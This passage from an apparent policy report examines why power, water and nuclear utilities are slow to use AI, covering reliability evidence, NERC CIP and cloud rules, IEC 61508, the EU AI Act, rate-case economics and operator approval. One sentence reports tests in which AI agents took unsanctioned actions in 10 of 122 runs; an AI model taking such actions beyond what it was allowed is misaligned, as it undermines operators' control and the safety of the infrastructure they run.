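Supporters of AI can reasonably object that nobody demands 3,400 years of evidence from a control-room operator. FirstEnergy's staff and conventional software both failed in 2003. Approval of older technology is also often less rigorous than it looks. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said the expensive analyses used to authorise critical systems "are so often wrong".

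Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper supports part of the objection. Civil aviation guidance then set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could show that software met one. Hardware certification traditionally accounted for parts wearing out but not for design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that even a moderately reliable machine could reduce risk in tasks where people are known to make many errors, such as some surgery.

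It is in some ways easier to show that older controls are reliable. Many have run for decades in large numbers, and their rules are simple enough for engineers to work out how they will behave in conditions that haven't occurred yet. Human operators make mistakes, but two operators at different utilities are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time than two copies of one AI model. Plants have also had a long time to add alarms, procedures and shutdown systems that catch common human errors.

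A fairer test would compare the AI with what it replaces. Suppose the operators of a plant make one dangerous mistake every ten years. To show that it is no worse, an AI system would need about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure, which 100 such plants combined could provide in under four months. If the existing control fails dangerously only once in 1,000 years, the same 100 plants would need 30 years. This comparison therefore makes it much easier to show that an AI system is reliable enough for tasks that people do badly than for replacing protection that already works very well.

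Even "no worse than the old system" can be hard to define. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm system, whose effect on safety depends on its false alarms, missed alarms and display, and on the operators' training. A model that misses half as many faults as the old system but raises ten times as many false alarms could make a plant safer or more dangerous, depending on whether staff still respond to its alarms.

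## What do regulators require, and where do the rules fall short?

The main safety and security rules for power and water contain almost no outright bans on AI. More often, regulators require evidence that a learned model can't provide, or don't say what evidence would be enough. Suppose the town wants a learned model to operate the inlet valve of the tank on the hill. The rules could get in the way like this:

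- A rule forbids it, for example by reserving valve control for programs that people wrote line by line. The town can only ask for the rule to change.
- A rule requires evidence that nobody can produce for this kind of software, such as a link from every safety requirement to the code that carries it out. The town needs better methods, or a regulator who accepts other evidence.
- No rule says how much evidence is enough. The town can test the model on ten years of storms and still not know whether an inspector would want twenty.

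The term "assurance gap" covers both missing criteria and evidence that can't be obtained. A regulator can write the missing criteria, but that won't help a utility that can't get the evidence to meet them.

### Security rules for the North American grid

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory security rules for the high-voltage grid. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and audits some utilities itself. The standards classify systems by how much harm their failure or misuse could do, whether or not they contain AI.

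CIP classifies systems as high, medium or low impact. A control centre, for example, becomes medium impact once it controls 1,500 MW of generation. More than 100 requirements and sub-requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems, according to *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, a 2025 blog post. Low-impact systems have far fewer.

A system is generally in scope only if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. This limit can exclude a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand, but not one that opens breakers. An assistant that advises operators during an emergency is harder to place, because an operator could follow bad advice within a minute or two.

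The rules are strictest for active control, which is also where utilities use AI least. The rules may be holding AI back there, but utilities may also be cautious because a mistake in active control would do the most damage.

### An update that the records miss

The CIP-010 standard governs changes to the more important systems. In its long-standing form, it requires a utility to record a baseline for each system: the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise any change to the baseline and check that the change hasn't weakened the system's security controls. For high-impact systems, it must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

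Suppose a control room has an assistant that suggests how to relieve overloaded lines. Its model is in a large data file, and the vendor replaces that file with a retrained version one night. If the utility treats the file as data rather than software, the baseline stays the same:

| | Before the update | After the update | In the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Version 11 | Version 11 | Yes |
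| Installed software | Assistant 4.0 | Assistant 4.0 | Yes |
| Open network ports | One | The same one | Yes |
| Security patches | Up to August | Up to August | Yes |
| Advice for a particular overload | Move 50 MW to the northern line | Wait | No |

If the model runs on the vendor's own server, the utility doesn't even have a file to inspect.

The vendor could instead deliver the new model as Assistant 4.1. The utility would then have to authorise the change and check its security controls. Those checks would show whether passwords and ports still work, but not whether "wait" is good advice. The obstacle here is that CIP-010 allows the model but sets no criteria for how well it must perform after an update.

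*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes other changes that can bypass the approval process. A vendor can switch on a new feature long after a product was approved, and staff can give an existing tool access to more data. The post also cites recent cases of AI tools exceeding their intended limits, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. None of these cases involved a utility or a silent model update, so they don't show how often the problem occurs on the grid. Ampyx Cyber also sells compliance advice, but anyone can confirm the gap by checking what the baseline contains.

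A utility could close much of the gap itself by testing the assistant every week on a fixed set of, say, 200 past overloads and asking the vendor to explain any changes in its answers. Johnson (2026) told the industry in May, in *2025-06 Project Update*, that NERC is also revising CIP-010 together with its supply-chain standard.

The CIP standards do already apply to AI in one respect, by governing what it can access. FERC's staff reported in October that their 2026 audits had found AI tools "increasingly embedded" in networks that the standards cover, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Utilities generally controlled what the tools could reach, though in different ways, and the auditors judged these controls under the standard for staff access. The audits show that the rules haven't kept AI out of regulated networks, but they can't show how common such tools are, because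 they were confidential and covered only "several" organisations.

### Can a large utility use AI in the cloud?

The CIP standards are a much bigger obstacle when the AI runs in the cloud. They were written on the assumption that a utility owns its computers, can list them, and can put a protected boundary around them. A cloud provider may run a program on one machine now and on another an hour later, choosing from thousands that also serve other customers. The utility can't list those machines, and the provider can't give an auditor separate evidence about each one.

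*Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (Folkerth, 2026) concludes that device-based standards cannot be applied to cloud services. Folkerth is on the team drafting the replacement but presents these views as personal. The 2025 blog post likewise calls most cloud use "impossible" for high- and medium-impact systems because providers can't supply the required evidence. *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* (Alrich) makes the slightly milder claim that larger utilities risk being found in violation of the rules if they monitor or operate the grid from the cloud.

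The standards require evidence about the computers an AI model runs on, and nobody can produce that evidence for the cloud. For a large control centre, this has almost the same effect as a ban, although the standards don't explicitly ban the cloud. Even a perfectly reliable model would fail this requirement if it ran there.

This affects some kinds of AI much more than others. A demand-forecasting model can run on an ordinary server in the utility's own building, but many of the most capable language models are available only through their developers' cloud services. A utility that wants a language model in its control centre therefore has to settle for one it can run itself. Some utilities already run their own. Stewart and colleagues report that Dairyland Power Cooperative built a private generative AI platform, VoltWrite, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives.

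The restriction can also weaken security by keeping a utility from buying better protection. Folkerth notes that on-site software for detecting intruders on individual computers is becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud versions.

NERC has been working on new rules since 2024. Its drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards, then decided this would take too many changes. It now plans a parallel series, numbered from 100, that permits cloud services with suitable controls. A utility could keep its main control system under the old standards and put a cloud-hosted historian under the new ones. About 85 companies commented on this plan, mostly positively, although many worried about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely.

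The team aimed to have a first ballot ready in September 2026. In August, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a training company's guide, the industry was still commenting informally on drafts of four standards. No standard in the series had been adopted, and HSI expected a formal ballot later in the year. After a successful ballot, NERC's board and FERC would still have to approve the standards. The Department of Energy published its own cloud security profile on 1 December, but it won't settle whether a utility complies with the CIP standards. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* describes the profile as entirely voluntary and notes that it mentions those standards only once.

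The new series would remove the obstacle to hosting, but it might not solve the problem of silent updates. It sets objectives, and each utility explains in a security plan how it meets them. A senior manager or a delegate would review the plan at least every 15 months. If a vendor retrains its model every month, there could be 15 versions between reviews, so the plan would need a procedure for checking each one.

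### Industrial safety

The CIP standards are about security. The main reference for functional safety is IEC 61508. Companies follow it because a law, a contract or an insurer requires it, or because it is accepted good practice.

The standard contains tables that rate software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). One entry covers AI, but only for correcting faults while a system is running. It makes no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer who still wants to use it should explain why in the safety plan and agree the reasons with the assessor. This is the closest any of the main rules comes to a ban, though it only strongly discourages one narrow technique. The current edition dates from 2010, before the recent growth of machine learning.

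The entry doesn't clearly apply to a model that determines when to close a valve, because that model isn't correcting software faults. The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle, because it calls for traced requirements and code reviews that can't be produced for a learned model.

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

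- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but developers can identify other measures that give it the properties it needs.
- Class III technology can't meet them, and nobody has identified measures that would make up for this.

The small network that judged whether two power lines were secure would probably be in class I or II, because engineers can prove some of its properties. A large language model that controls a breaker would probably be in class III.

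The report also distinguishes between AI that is part of the safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop it, and AI that is outside it altogether. If a float switch stops the tank from overflowing regardless of what the model does, the model needs much less evidence than it would if it replaced the switch. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) likewise points to the report's use of conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and describes a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control from it in time.

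TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that an assessor could check a product against. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025, is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A published specification would give developers criteria, but developers of class III systems would still lack the evidence to show that they meet those criteria.

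### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators also rely mainly on rules that predate machine learning. In the US, a plant can change its equipment without the NRC's prior approval if the change meets certain conditions. One is that the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. A plant can usually show this for a new pump of a familiar type. For a learned controller, the plant would need a credible estimate of how often the controller fails, and demonstrating a very low failure rate can take thousands of years of testing.

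UK law sets goals rather than prescribing technology. A nuclear plant must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that it has done so. For software in a safety system, ONR has long expected separate arguments that the developers followed good practice throughout and that independent checks on the finished product justify confidence in it. The argument from good practice is weaker for a learned model because so much of the model's behaviour comes from data. The independent checks would have to make up for this, but they are also subject to the limits on testing.

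Neither the NRC nor ONR bans AI. In September 2024 they and Canada's nuclear regulator published joint principles for its use. The regulators acknowledged that nuclear standards didn't yet address the special features of AI, and advised developers to begin with established safety and security engineering. The principles don't set a threshold that AI systems must meet.

The main obstacle to using AI in a reactor's safety systems is that nobody can yet supply the necessary evidence. The rules are far less restrictive for AI that searches maintenance records or schedules inspections. Such uses are near the bottom of the NRC's five-level scheme as long as they can't affect safety, security or control.

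### Who reviews AI in water supply?

In the US, apparently nobody specifically reviews the software that controls water treatment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for drinking water, and state agencies typically approve the design of treatment plants and license their operators. These rules mostly concern the water and the treatment process.

In the storm described earlier, the dosing model left no chlorine in the water for five hours. Under federal rules, water that a works takes from a river must not enter the pipes with less than 0.2 milligrams of disinfectant per litre for more than four hours. The town would have broken this rule whether a model, a PLC or an operator had chosen the dose. But no federal rule would have required anyone to test the model on storm water beforehand.

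A 2018 federal law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including computers and automated controls, every five years. They must certify to the EPA that they have done this but don't submit the assessment itself, so the EPA wouldn't see whether a utility had examined its dosing model carefully or left it out. Most US water systems are too small for the law to cover.

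Federal regulators do little to stop a water utility from using AI for control, but they also offer no criteria for deciding whether the AI is good enough. If the water makes people ill, the utility can't point to an approved test that the model passed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law on AI in infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the management or operation of water, gas, heating or electricity supply, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. They take "safety component" to mean one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service.

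It isn't always clear which models count as safety components under the Act. Its introductory text gives monitoring water pressure as an example, so a model that detects burst mains probably qualifies, while one that predicts next week's demand probably doesn't. A model that controls chlorine dosing is harder to classify. Its failure could make people ill, which fits the Act's main definition. But the introductory text describes safety components as things the system can function without, and a waterworks can't function without dosing. A vendor could therefore argue that a model that directly controls chlorine isn't high-risk, even though one that only monitors pressure is. A court might well reject such an odd result.

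The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose. It must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act allows fully automated operation. People must still be able to oversee the system, and where appropriate, the system must have built-in limits that it can't override.

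Before selling the system, the supplier must assess whether it conforms to the Act. For infrastructure, suppliers normally do this without an outside inspector. If a system keeps learning after sale, planned changes that the supplier described in the first assessment don't require a new one. This deals with model updates more directly than CIP-010 does, but it depends on the supplier correctly predicting how the model will change.

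These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that would explain how to meet them weren't ready. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered an inquiry into how the state's gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The utilities must file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses, along with their AI policies and procedures, according to passages of the order quoted in Utility Dive. The commission will then judge whether those procedures are adequate.

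The utilities will have to report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the order as one of the first of its kind in the country and says the utilities have 60 days to submit their first filings, so these are due around 16 November.

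The order defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. This broad wording, which comes from US law, can include fixed control logic. One utility might list every automatic relay while another lists only its neural networks, and the second would appear to use much less AI. The question about model type should help distinguish relays from neural networks, but only if utilities answer it consistently.

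The uses that the commission already knew about are mostly forecasting and decision support. Utilities predict outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage vegetation. National Grid uses GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. But the commission acknowledged that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear". Since even regulators with authority over these companies lack this information, it is not surprising that the public surveys are so uninformative.

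The order collects information and does not forbid any of these uses. In it, the commission names risks such as invented answers, bias and cyberattack, and promises to compare utilities' procedures with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", a phrase that could refer to several quite different documents. Until the commission says what it considers adequate, the obstacle is again a lack of criteria.

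### Do the rules cause the delay?

The table sorts each set of rules by the main obstacle it presents to AI.

| Rules | Main obstacle | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010 on changes to systems | Missing criteria | A required test of a model's behaviour after each update |
| Other CIP standards, for cloud services | Unobtainable evidence | The new 100 series |
| IEC 61508 | Unobtainable evidence, especially at higher SILs | New methods, and a specification that accepts them |
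| US and UK nuclear rules, for safety systems | Unobtainable evidence | Accepted ways to estimate how often a model fails |
| US water rules | Missing criteria | A body with the task of reviewing control software |
| EU AI Act | Missing criteria | Technical standards, before December 2027 |
| New York order | Missing criteria | A named framework and a pass mark |

None of the entries is an outright ban. The clearest bans came from the utilities themselves, some of which prohibited public AI tools.

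The best-known argument that regulation slows adoption comes from Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory. They report that many smaller electric utilities adopted cloud services rapidly because regulators supervise them less closely than large ones. Folkerth's slides give a supporting example of small companies that run the control centres for their power plants in the cloud. Some are growing past the 1,500 MW threshold, above which the same software that was acceptable before can put them in breach of the standards.

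This is fairly good evidence about the cloud but much weaker evidence about AI. Stewart and colleagues say only that small utilities have "likely" adopted AI faster too, and give no figures. They also offer another explanation for why small utilities moved to the cloud first, which is that they wanted to cut costs and improve reliability. Small utilities often can't build their own systems, so they buy services, which increasingly run in the cloud. They might have moved first even if the same rules had applied to everyone.

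Other evidence in the same report suggests that small utilities are slower. They have less freedom to experiment and too little bargaining power to get vendors to adapt a product, whereas large ones have test facilities and research partners. The report also cites an article headlined "Co-ops not ready to use the cloud for electric grid operations". The 2025 blog post mentions only a few known cases of low-impact control centres in the cloud, although the rules allow them. Small utilities may have moved their billing or office software quickly while remaining cautious about their control systems.

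A better test would compare companies just below and just above the threshold, because they are similar in size but face different rules. Suppose 30% of companies with 1,200 to 1,500 MW ran control centres in the cloud, but only 5% of those with 1,500 to 1,800 MW did. Regulation would be the obvious explanation for the gap. If the figures were 12% and 10%, something else would have to explain the low adoption. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the cloud, let alone for AI.

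Another approach is to look at places with few rules. The CIP standards mostly don't cover local distribution networks, where Entergy Louisiana uses automatic rerouting, the one working example of active control described earlier. Lee's reports of early AI agents came partly from battery, solar and wind farms, many of which are small enough to face lighter rules. This fits the view that regulation slows adoption. But a mistake on a local network also affects fewer people than one on a major transmission line, so a cautious engineer would start there anyway. US waterworks would make a better test, since a mistake there can be serious and nobody reviews the AI. If AI control were rare there too, regulation could hardly be the main cause, but the figures needed to check this don't exist.

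There is little evidence that the EU's AI Act has slowed adoption. Its duties for high-risk systems haven't started to apply, and the share of European utilities using AI in 2025 was already well above the average for all companies. The Act may have discouraged a few projects in advance, but AI was rarely used to control infrastructure even before the Act was drafted.

Some people argue instead that clear rules would speed adoption. The best evidence again comes from cloud computing. According to the 2025 blog post, the standards permit its use for low-impact control centres and for storing sensitive information about larger systems in online software. The writer knows of only a few companies doing either, and blames the lack of guidance on how to do so while staying compliant. If that is right, permission alone isn't enough, because a utility that can't tell what an auditor will accept may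 prefer to do nothing. But this is one person's impression, and other companies may not have wanted the services.

Stewart and colleagues describe similar uncertainty about AI. There is no standard way to test a model for use on the grid, rules may differ between states, and nobody knows whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator would be liable for an accident. A manager has good reason to delay adopting a tool that would save $200,000 a year if they might be personally blamed for a blackout. An approved test would make the decision to adopt it easier.

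However, clear criteria help only if utilities can meet them. IEC 61508 specifies failure rates clearly enough to show that a learned controller falls short at SIL 3. If the EU's technical standards demanded comparable evidence for every safety component, vendors that now hope to pass would know that they can't, and AI control would become rarer. Clear rules are more likely to speed the adoption of warning and advisory systems, for which useful evidence takes months rather than centuries to collect.

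Some obstacles to adoption would remain even without regulation. The utilities that Wilden describes can't reconstruct what their AI systems read or did, so a sensible engineer would hesitate to let those systems open breakers.

On this evidence, regulation probably delays one important group of uses, cloud-hosted AI connected to the control systems of large North American power companies. It explains little about the pace of adoption in forecasting, which the rules barely touch. Regulation and ordinary engineering caution both discourage the use of AI for active control, and nobody has separated their effects. The new cloud standards may help to do so. If large utilities adopt cloud-hosted AI quickly once the standards take effect, the old standards were holding them back.

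## How far do old equipment, scarce data and money explain the delay?

Even if someone proved that a learned model could run the tank on the hill safely, and every regulator accepted the proof, the town would still have to connect the model to a 15-year-old PLC, find enough records to train it, and pay for it. These obstacles affect forecasting and advice as well as control, so they could slow even the uses that raise few safety concerns.

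### Old controllers

Many older controllers store a reading as a number in a numbered memory location, without a name or a unit. The same depth might be 310 in one controller (centimetres), 3.1 in another (metres) and 62 in a third (per cent of a 5-metre tank). The operator's screen already converts these numbers, but someone has to find the conversions and repeat them for the AI model. A utility with 50 sites and 40 readings at each has 2,000 readings to check.

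Older controllers also tend to have little more memory and processing power than their original job needed. A model can run on a separate computer instead, but sending data back and forth takes time, which is a problem for equipment that must respond within a second, like the battery. Stewart and colleagues suggest using a smaller model, sending only the most urgent signals in real time, or running the model on the device itself, which requires spare computing power. The meter company Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run at the meter. This helps utilities that are buying new meters much more than those that installed simpler ones five years ago.

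A forecast of tomorrow's demand avoids most of these problems because it can use readings from the data historian and can take hours to run. Old equipment therefore explains slow adoption of fast control much better than slow adoption of forecasting.

### A dozen failed transformers

Stewart and colleagues give the example of a utility that wants to predict transformer failures but has only a dozen in its records. That may be too few for a model that learns purely from data.

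Suppose the utility owns 10,000 transformers. A model that labels them all healthy is right 99.88% of the time but misses all 12 failures. To test whether a better model works, the utility has to keep some of the failures out of the training data. If it holds back four, only eight are left for training. If the model then catches three of the four, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. If it caught 300 out of 400, the interval would be about 71% to 79%.

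The twelve failures may also have little in common, because lightning destroyed some of the transformers and others overheated or leaked oil. Good maintenance makes failure data even scarcer, because if a crew replaces a transformer after 30 years, nobody learns when it would have failed.

A utility with few recorded transformer failures could add simulated ones, or start from a model trained on a related problem, which engineers call transfer learning. A vendor could also pool records from many utilities. A hundred utilities with a dozen failures each have 1,200 between them, although their transformers differ in make, age and climate.

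Even a mediocre model can be worth having if it is used only for advice. Suppose it catches nine of twelve failures in advance and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy transformers, or about 100. Crews then inspect about 109 transformers to find the nine. At $500 per inspection and $50,000 per failure, the inspections cost about $55,000 and could prevent $450,000 in losses. But if software automatically disconnected every flagged transformer, it would cut off customers unnecessarily about 100 times.

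### Records in different places

A utility may have plenty of data and still struggle to use it. Stewart and colleagues describe equipment records in one database, outage history in another and weather in a third. Someone has to find them all, match them up and work out who keeps each one accurate.

The readings also arrive at different rates. In one of their examples, phasor measurement units, which track the grid's voltage and current very precisely, take 30 readings a second, while SCADA takes one every four seconds and weather data arrive every five minutes. A disturbance lasting a tenth of a second would show up in about three of the phasor readings but have only a one-in-40 chance of coinciding with a SCADA reading, so a model trained on SCADA data alone would usually have no record of it.

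Stewart and colleagues say that preparing data can take up to 80% of the time needed to develop a model. Their source is a blog post about data science in general, so the figure is only a rule of thumb.

### How a regulated utility earns its return

In the US, a state commission usually sets the prices of a privately owned utility, in a proceeding called a rate case. *The Power of Accounting* (Brockbank, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic formula:

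allowed revenue = (rate base × rate of return) + operating expenses

The rate base is the value of the power lines, pumps and other assets on which the commission lets the utility earn a return. The utility also recovers operating expenses, such as wages and repairs, but earns no return on them.

Suppose a utility wants AI forecasting software. It can buy the software for $5 million and run it on its own computers, or subscribe for five years at $1 million a year. If it buys, customers repay $1 million a year as the software loses value, plus a return on whatever they haven't yet repaid. The return is 8% because half the money comes from lenders at 6% and half from shareholders at 10%. The unpaid balance is $5 million at the start of the first year and falls by $1 million each year. The five yearly balances add up to $15 million, so the total return is 8% of that, or $1.2 million.

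| Over five years, ignoring tax | Purchase | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the software | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Interest for lenders | $0.45 million | 0 |
| Return for shareholders | $0.75 million | 0 |
| Total that customers pay | $6.20 million | $5.00 million |

Shareholders have to tie up money in the purchase to earn the $750,000, so they gain only if the 10% return is more than they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If it is, the utility has a reason to buy even when the subscription is cheaper or better. Economists have studied this bias towards capital spending since Averch and Johnson described it in 1962.

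The bias may affect which kind of AI utilities choose more than whether they use AI at all. Utilities can earn a return on software that runs on their own servers and on new meters with built-in AI. The bias mainly discourages cloud subscriptions, the way many of the most capable models are sold.

AI that makes construction unnecessary creates a bigger conflict. CSIS describes tools that use local weather data to calculate how much power a line can safely carry, which on a cool or windy day is more than the usual fixed limit. It says transmission congestion costs the US over $20 billion a year. Suppose such a tool costs $200,000 a year and saves a utility from building a $50 million line. Customers save far more than the tool costs, but shareholders lose a $2.5 million return in the first year alone (10% on half of $50 million). Letting the utility earn a return on the $200,000 would barely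 offset that loss.

### Can cloud software now earn a return?

Utilities can treat part of the cost of a cloud service as capital. In December 2019, FERC's accounting staff told them to do so for setup costs, such as configuring the software and connecting it to other systems, wherever general US accounting rules do. The yearly subscription usually remains an operating expense, so most of the $5 million in the example would still earn no return.

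Brockbank and colleagues describe the 2019 document as an order that puts these costs in the rate base. That seems too strong. FERC's *Accounting Matters* lists it as a guidance letter, which utilities must follow in their accounts unless the commission overrides it. FERC's *Accounting and Reporting Treatment of Certain Renewable Energy Assets* (2023) says that accounting rules don't dictate what utilities may charge. State commissions still decide that for most customers, and they have reached different answers:

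- New York announced in 2016 that utilities could capitalise prepaid service contracts, according to Utility Dive.
- Wisconsin let Madison Gas and Electric include four cloud contracts worth $1.7 million in its rate base in 2020.
- Mississippi let a utility defer one-off technology costs in 2022, including training and data conversion, which AI projects also need.
- Illinois rejected a rule that would have split cloud spending 80–20 between capital and operating costs. Greentech Media's *Utility Cloud Computing's Capex Problem and a Setback for a Potential Solution* reports that the majority saw too little protection for consumers.

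The Illinois commissioners had a point, since customers in the example pay $1.2 million more when the software earns a return. Canada has the problem too. KPMG (2023) concluded that Ontario's rules may discourage electric utilities from using the cloud because many cloud investments fall outside the rate base.

Federal accounting rules for utilities have changed little since 2019. New accounts for software took effect in January 2025, but PwC's *Financial reporting to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026) explains that these mostly move costs from one category to another.

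Brockbank and colleagues tested whether utilities use more cloud computing when they can earn a return on what they spend on it. They compared 41 utilities that seemed to have approval to capitalise cloud costs with 15 that seemed not to. The first group's recorded cloud spending rose from just over $3 million in 2017 to $81.7 million in 2022, while the second group recorded none in any of those years.

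This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured spending by searching for words such as "cloud" and "software" among regulatory assets, which are costs that a regulator has agreed the utility can recover later. They acknowledge that a utility without approval could use a lot of cloud computing and still show zero spending on this measure. Some of the rise may therefore be existing spending that moved to a different line in the accounts. The researchers also inferred approval mostly from whether a rate case contained the phrase "cloud computing" or "software as a service".

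The study's other results depend less on how utilities label costs. After approval, the average outage became 46 to 55 minutes shorter relative to the comparison group, and fines fell, though outages were not significantly less frequent. This benefit is surprisingly large for recorded spending of about $2 million per utility in 2022, and utilities that sought approval may also have been modernising in other ways. The study is moderate evidence that accounting affects cloud adoption, but only indirect evidence about AI.

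### Who gains, and who gets the blame?

In the earlier blackout example, the utility kept the $5 million a year that its AI tool saved. A regulated utility typically keeps such savings only until the next rate case, when the commission lowers its allowed expenses. If that case is two years away, the utility gains $10 million and customers get the savings from then on. A commission can use this delay to reward a utility for cutting costs. Under one option that Utility Dive describes, the utility keeps the full difference between its planned and actual spending until the next rate case.

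The utility, however, still bears most of the blame for an outage. Suppose the forecast that was 2 GW too low came from a vendor's AI model, and half a million homes lost power. Customers and the commission would turn to the utility first, and the commission could refuse to let the utility recover costs judged imprudent. The utility could claim against the vendor, but software contracts often limit liability to about a year's fees. Under that limit, a utility that paid $1 million a year in fees and lost $30 million would have to absorb at least $29 million.

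The vendor might also argue that the utility had supplied bad data, and the operator might say that managers had told staff to trust the model. A forecast may be the simplest case, because if the model had opened a breaker itself, the breaker's manufacturer could be involved too.

A conventional forecast can be just as wrong as an AI forecast, and the utility is responsible for either. But a utility that used the same method as everyone else has a good defence against a charge of imprudence, which the first utility to use a new model lacks. Each utility therefore has a reason to let another go first, even if all of them would benefit from someone trying the model. Once most utilities use AI forecasts, a utility that still forecasts the old way may have to explain why.

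### Large utilities and small water systems

Stewart and colleagues report that Southern California Edison, a large utility, has its own chatbot for engineers, which draws on the company's telecoms manuals and data. Sulphur Springs, an electric cooperative in Arizona, uses a commercial chat service to answer members' questions after hours.

Staffing costs help explain why small utilities tend to buy AI rather than build it. Suppose an AI system needs two engineers, who together cost $300,000 a year. That is 30 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers, but $100 per customer for a water utility with 3,000. If the small utility spends $60,000 a year on electricity for pumping and AI saves 10% of it, the gain is $6,000. Fifty such utilities would have to share the engineers to break even. These figures are invented, and data on what AI costs small water utilities are hard to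 find.

The small system could instead buy a product that needs almost no attention, but then its staff might not notice if the model drifted. It also has little power to make a vendor change the product. Some vendors are utility specialists adding AI, and others are AI companies that see utilities as a new market. A large company can test whether a vendor understands both fields, but a town with one operator mostly has to trust the salesperson. Vendor bankruptcy, which Lee worries about, is also most serious for small systems, because they are less likely to have anyone who could replace the product. Cooperatives can reduce this dependence by sharing a service, as rural electric cooperatives can with Dairyland's VoltWrite.

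Cooperatives and town waterworks have no outside shareholders, so the bias towards capital spending should be weaker. They may still find it easier to fund equipment than subscriptions. The main US federal loan programme for drinking water, for example, pays for construction and equipment but not for running costs.

### Do these causes matter more than safety?

The clearest surveys about obstacles are about the cloud. Brockbank and colleagues cite a survey of 152 US utilities in which 58% said they had chosen to run software on their own computers because they couldn't earn a return on cloud services. The survey came from the non-profit Cloud for Utilities, and managers who want regulators to allow a return have a reason to give that answer.

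Brockbank and colleagues also surveyed 108 people and got 18 replies. Ten respondents said utilities avoid the cloud because they emphasise capital investment over technology. Other common reasons were the process of getting rates approved, implementation costs and security. Only two chose a lack of benefits. But all 18 worked for organisations that already used the cloud, most often for customer service and accounting. Money may therefore slow adoption without preventing it, and the survey is weak evidence about control rooms.

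With AI, the reported obstacles are more about trust. For example, Wilden describes outputs that can't be audited, and a survey cited by CSIS found that grid operators were sceptical. In that survey, 70% used AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it for daily operations such as load forecasting. Scarce data can't easily explain that gap, since load forecasting has more data to draw on. A utility that records demand every hour has 87,600 readings after ten years, but it may have recorded only a dozen transformer failures.

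None of this evidence shows whether reliability matters more than data, old equipment or cost. Respondents may also prefer to cite safety because it sounds more responsible than saving money.

NERC's 2024 survey offers a partial test of these explanations. Load forecasting scored higher than predicting equipment failures, but we would expect that whether the main obstacle was safety or scarce data. Drafting switching orders scored lowest of the three. Large utilities write these orders routinely, so there should be plenty of examples to learn from, and software that only drafts them needs no new equipment in the field. The low score therefore suggests that people were worried about mistakes.

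Grid operators such as ERCOT and PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, have large technical staffs. They don't run for profit, so they have no shareholders who would gain from capital spending. Yet ERCOT reported using machine learning only for forecasting and detection. PJM (2024) concluded from its own experiments that AI has enormous potential, but that this "will not be fully realized overnight". The profit motive therefore can't be the main reason these organisations are cautious.

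Lee reports early AI agents at battery, solar and wind farms, but these cases tell us much less about the cause of the delay. The farms have lighter rules and smaller stakes, but they also tend to have newer equipment and better digital records, and their owners can often keep the money they save. We would expect AI control to start there under any of the explanations, so the fact that it did doesn't favour one over another.

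A better test would look only at utilities that already have a working model. Suppose 100 utilities use AI to recommend voltage settings and have equipment that can apply those settings remotely. They have all paid for the software and found the data. If only five let the model apply the settings itself, the other 95 would be holding back mostly because of safety, regulation or fear of blame. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

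## Can human supervision or engineered limits make AI control acceptable?

A utility with a working model still has to decide whether to let it apply the settings it chooses. The usual safeguards are a person who can stop the model or separate conventional software that restricts what it can do. Both are meant to keep the plant safe even when the model is wrong, so nobody has to prove it is always right.

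### Approval before action

In the simplest arrangement, the AI recommends an action and an operator must approve it before anything happens. The operator needs time to check the recommendation and must be willing to reject it.

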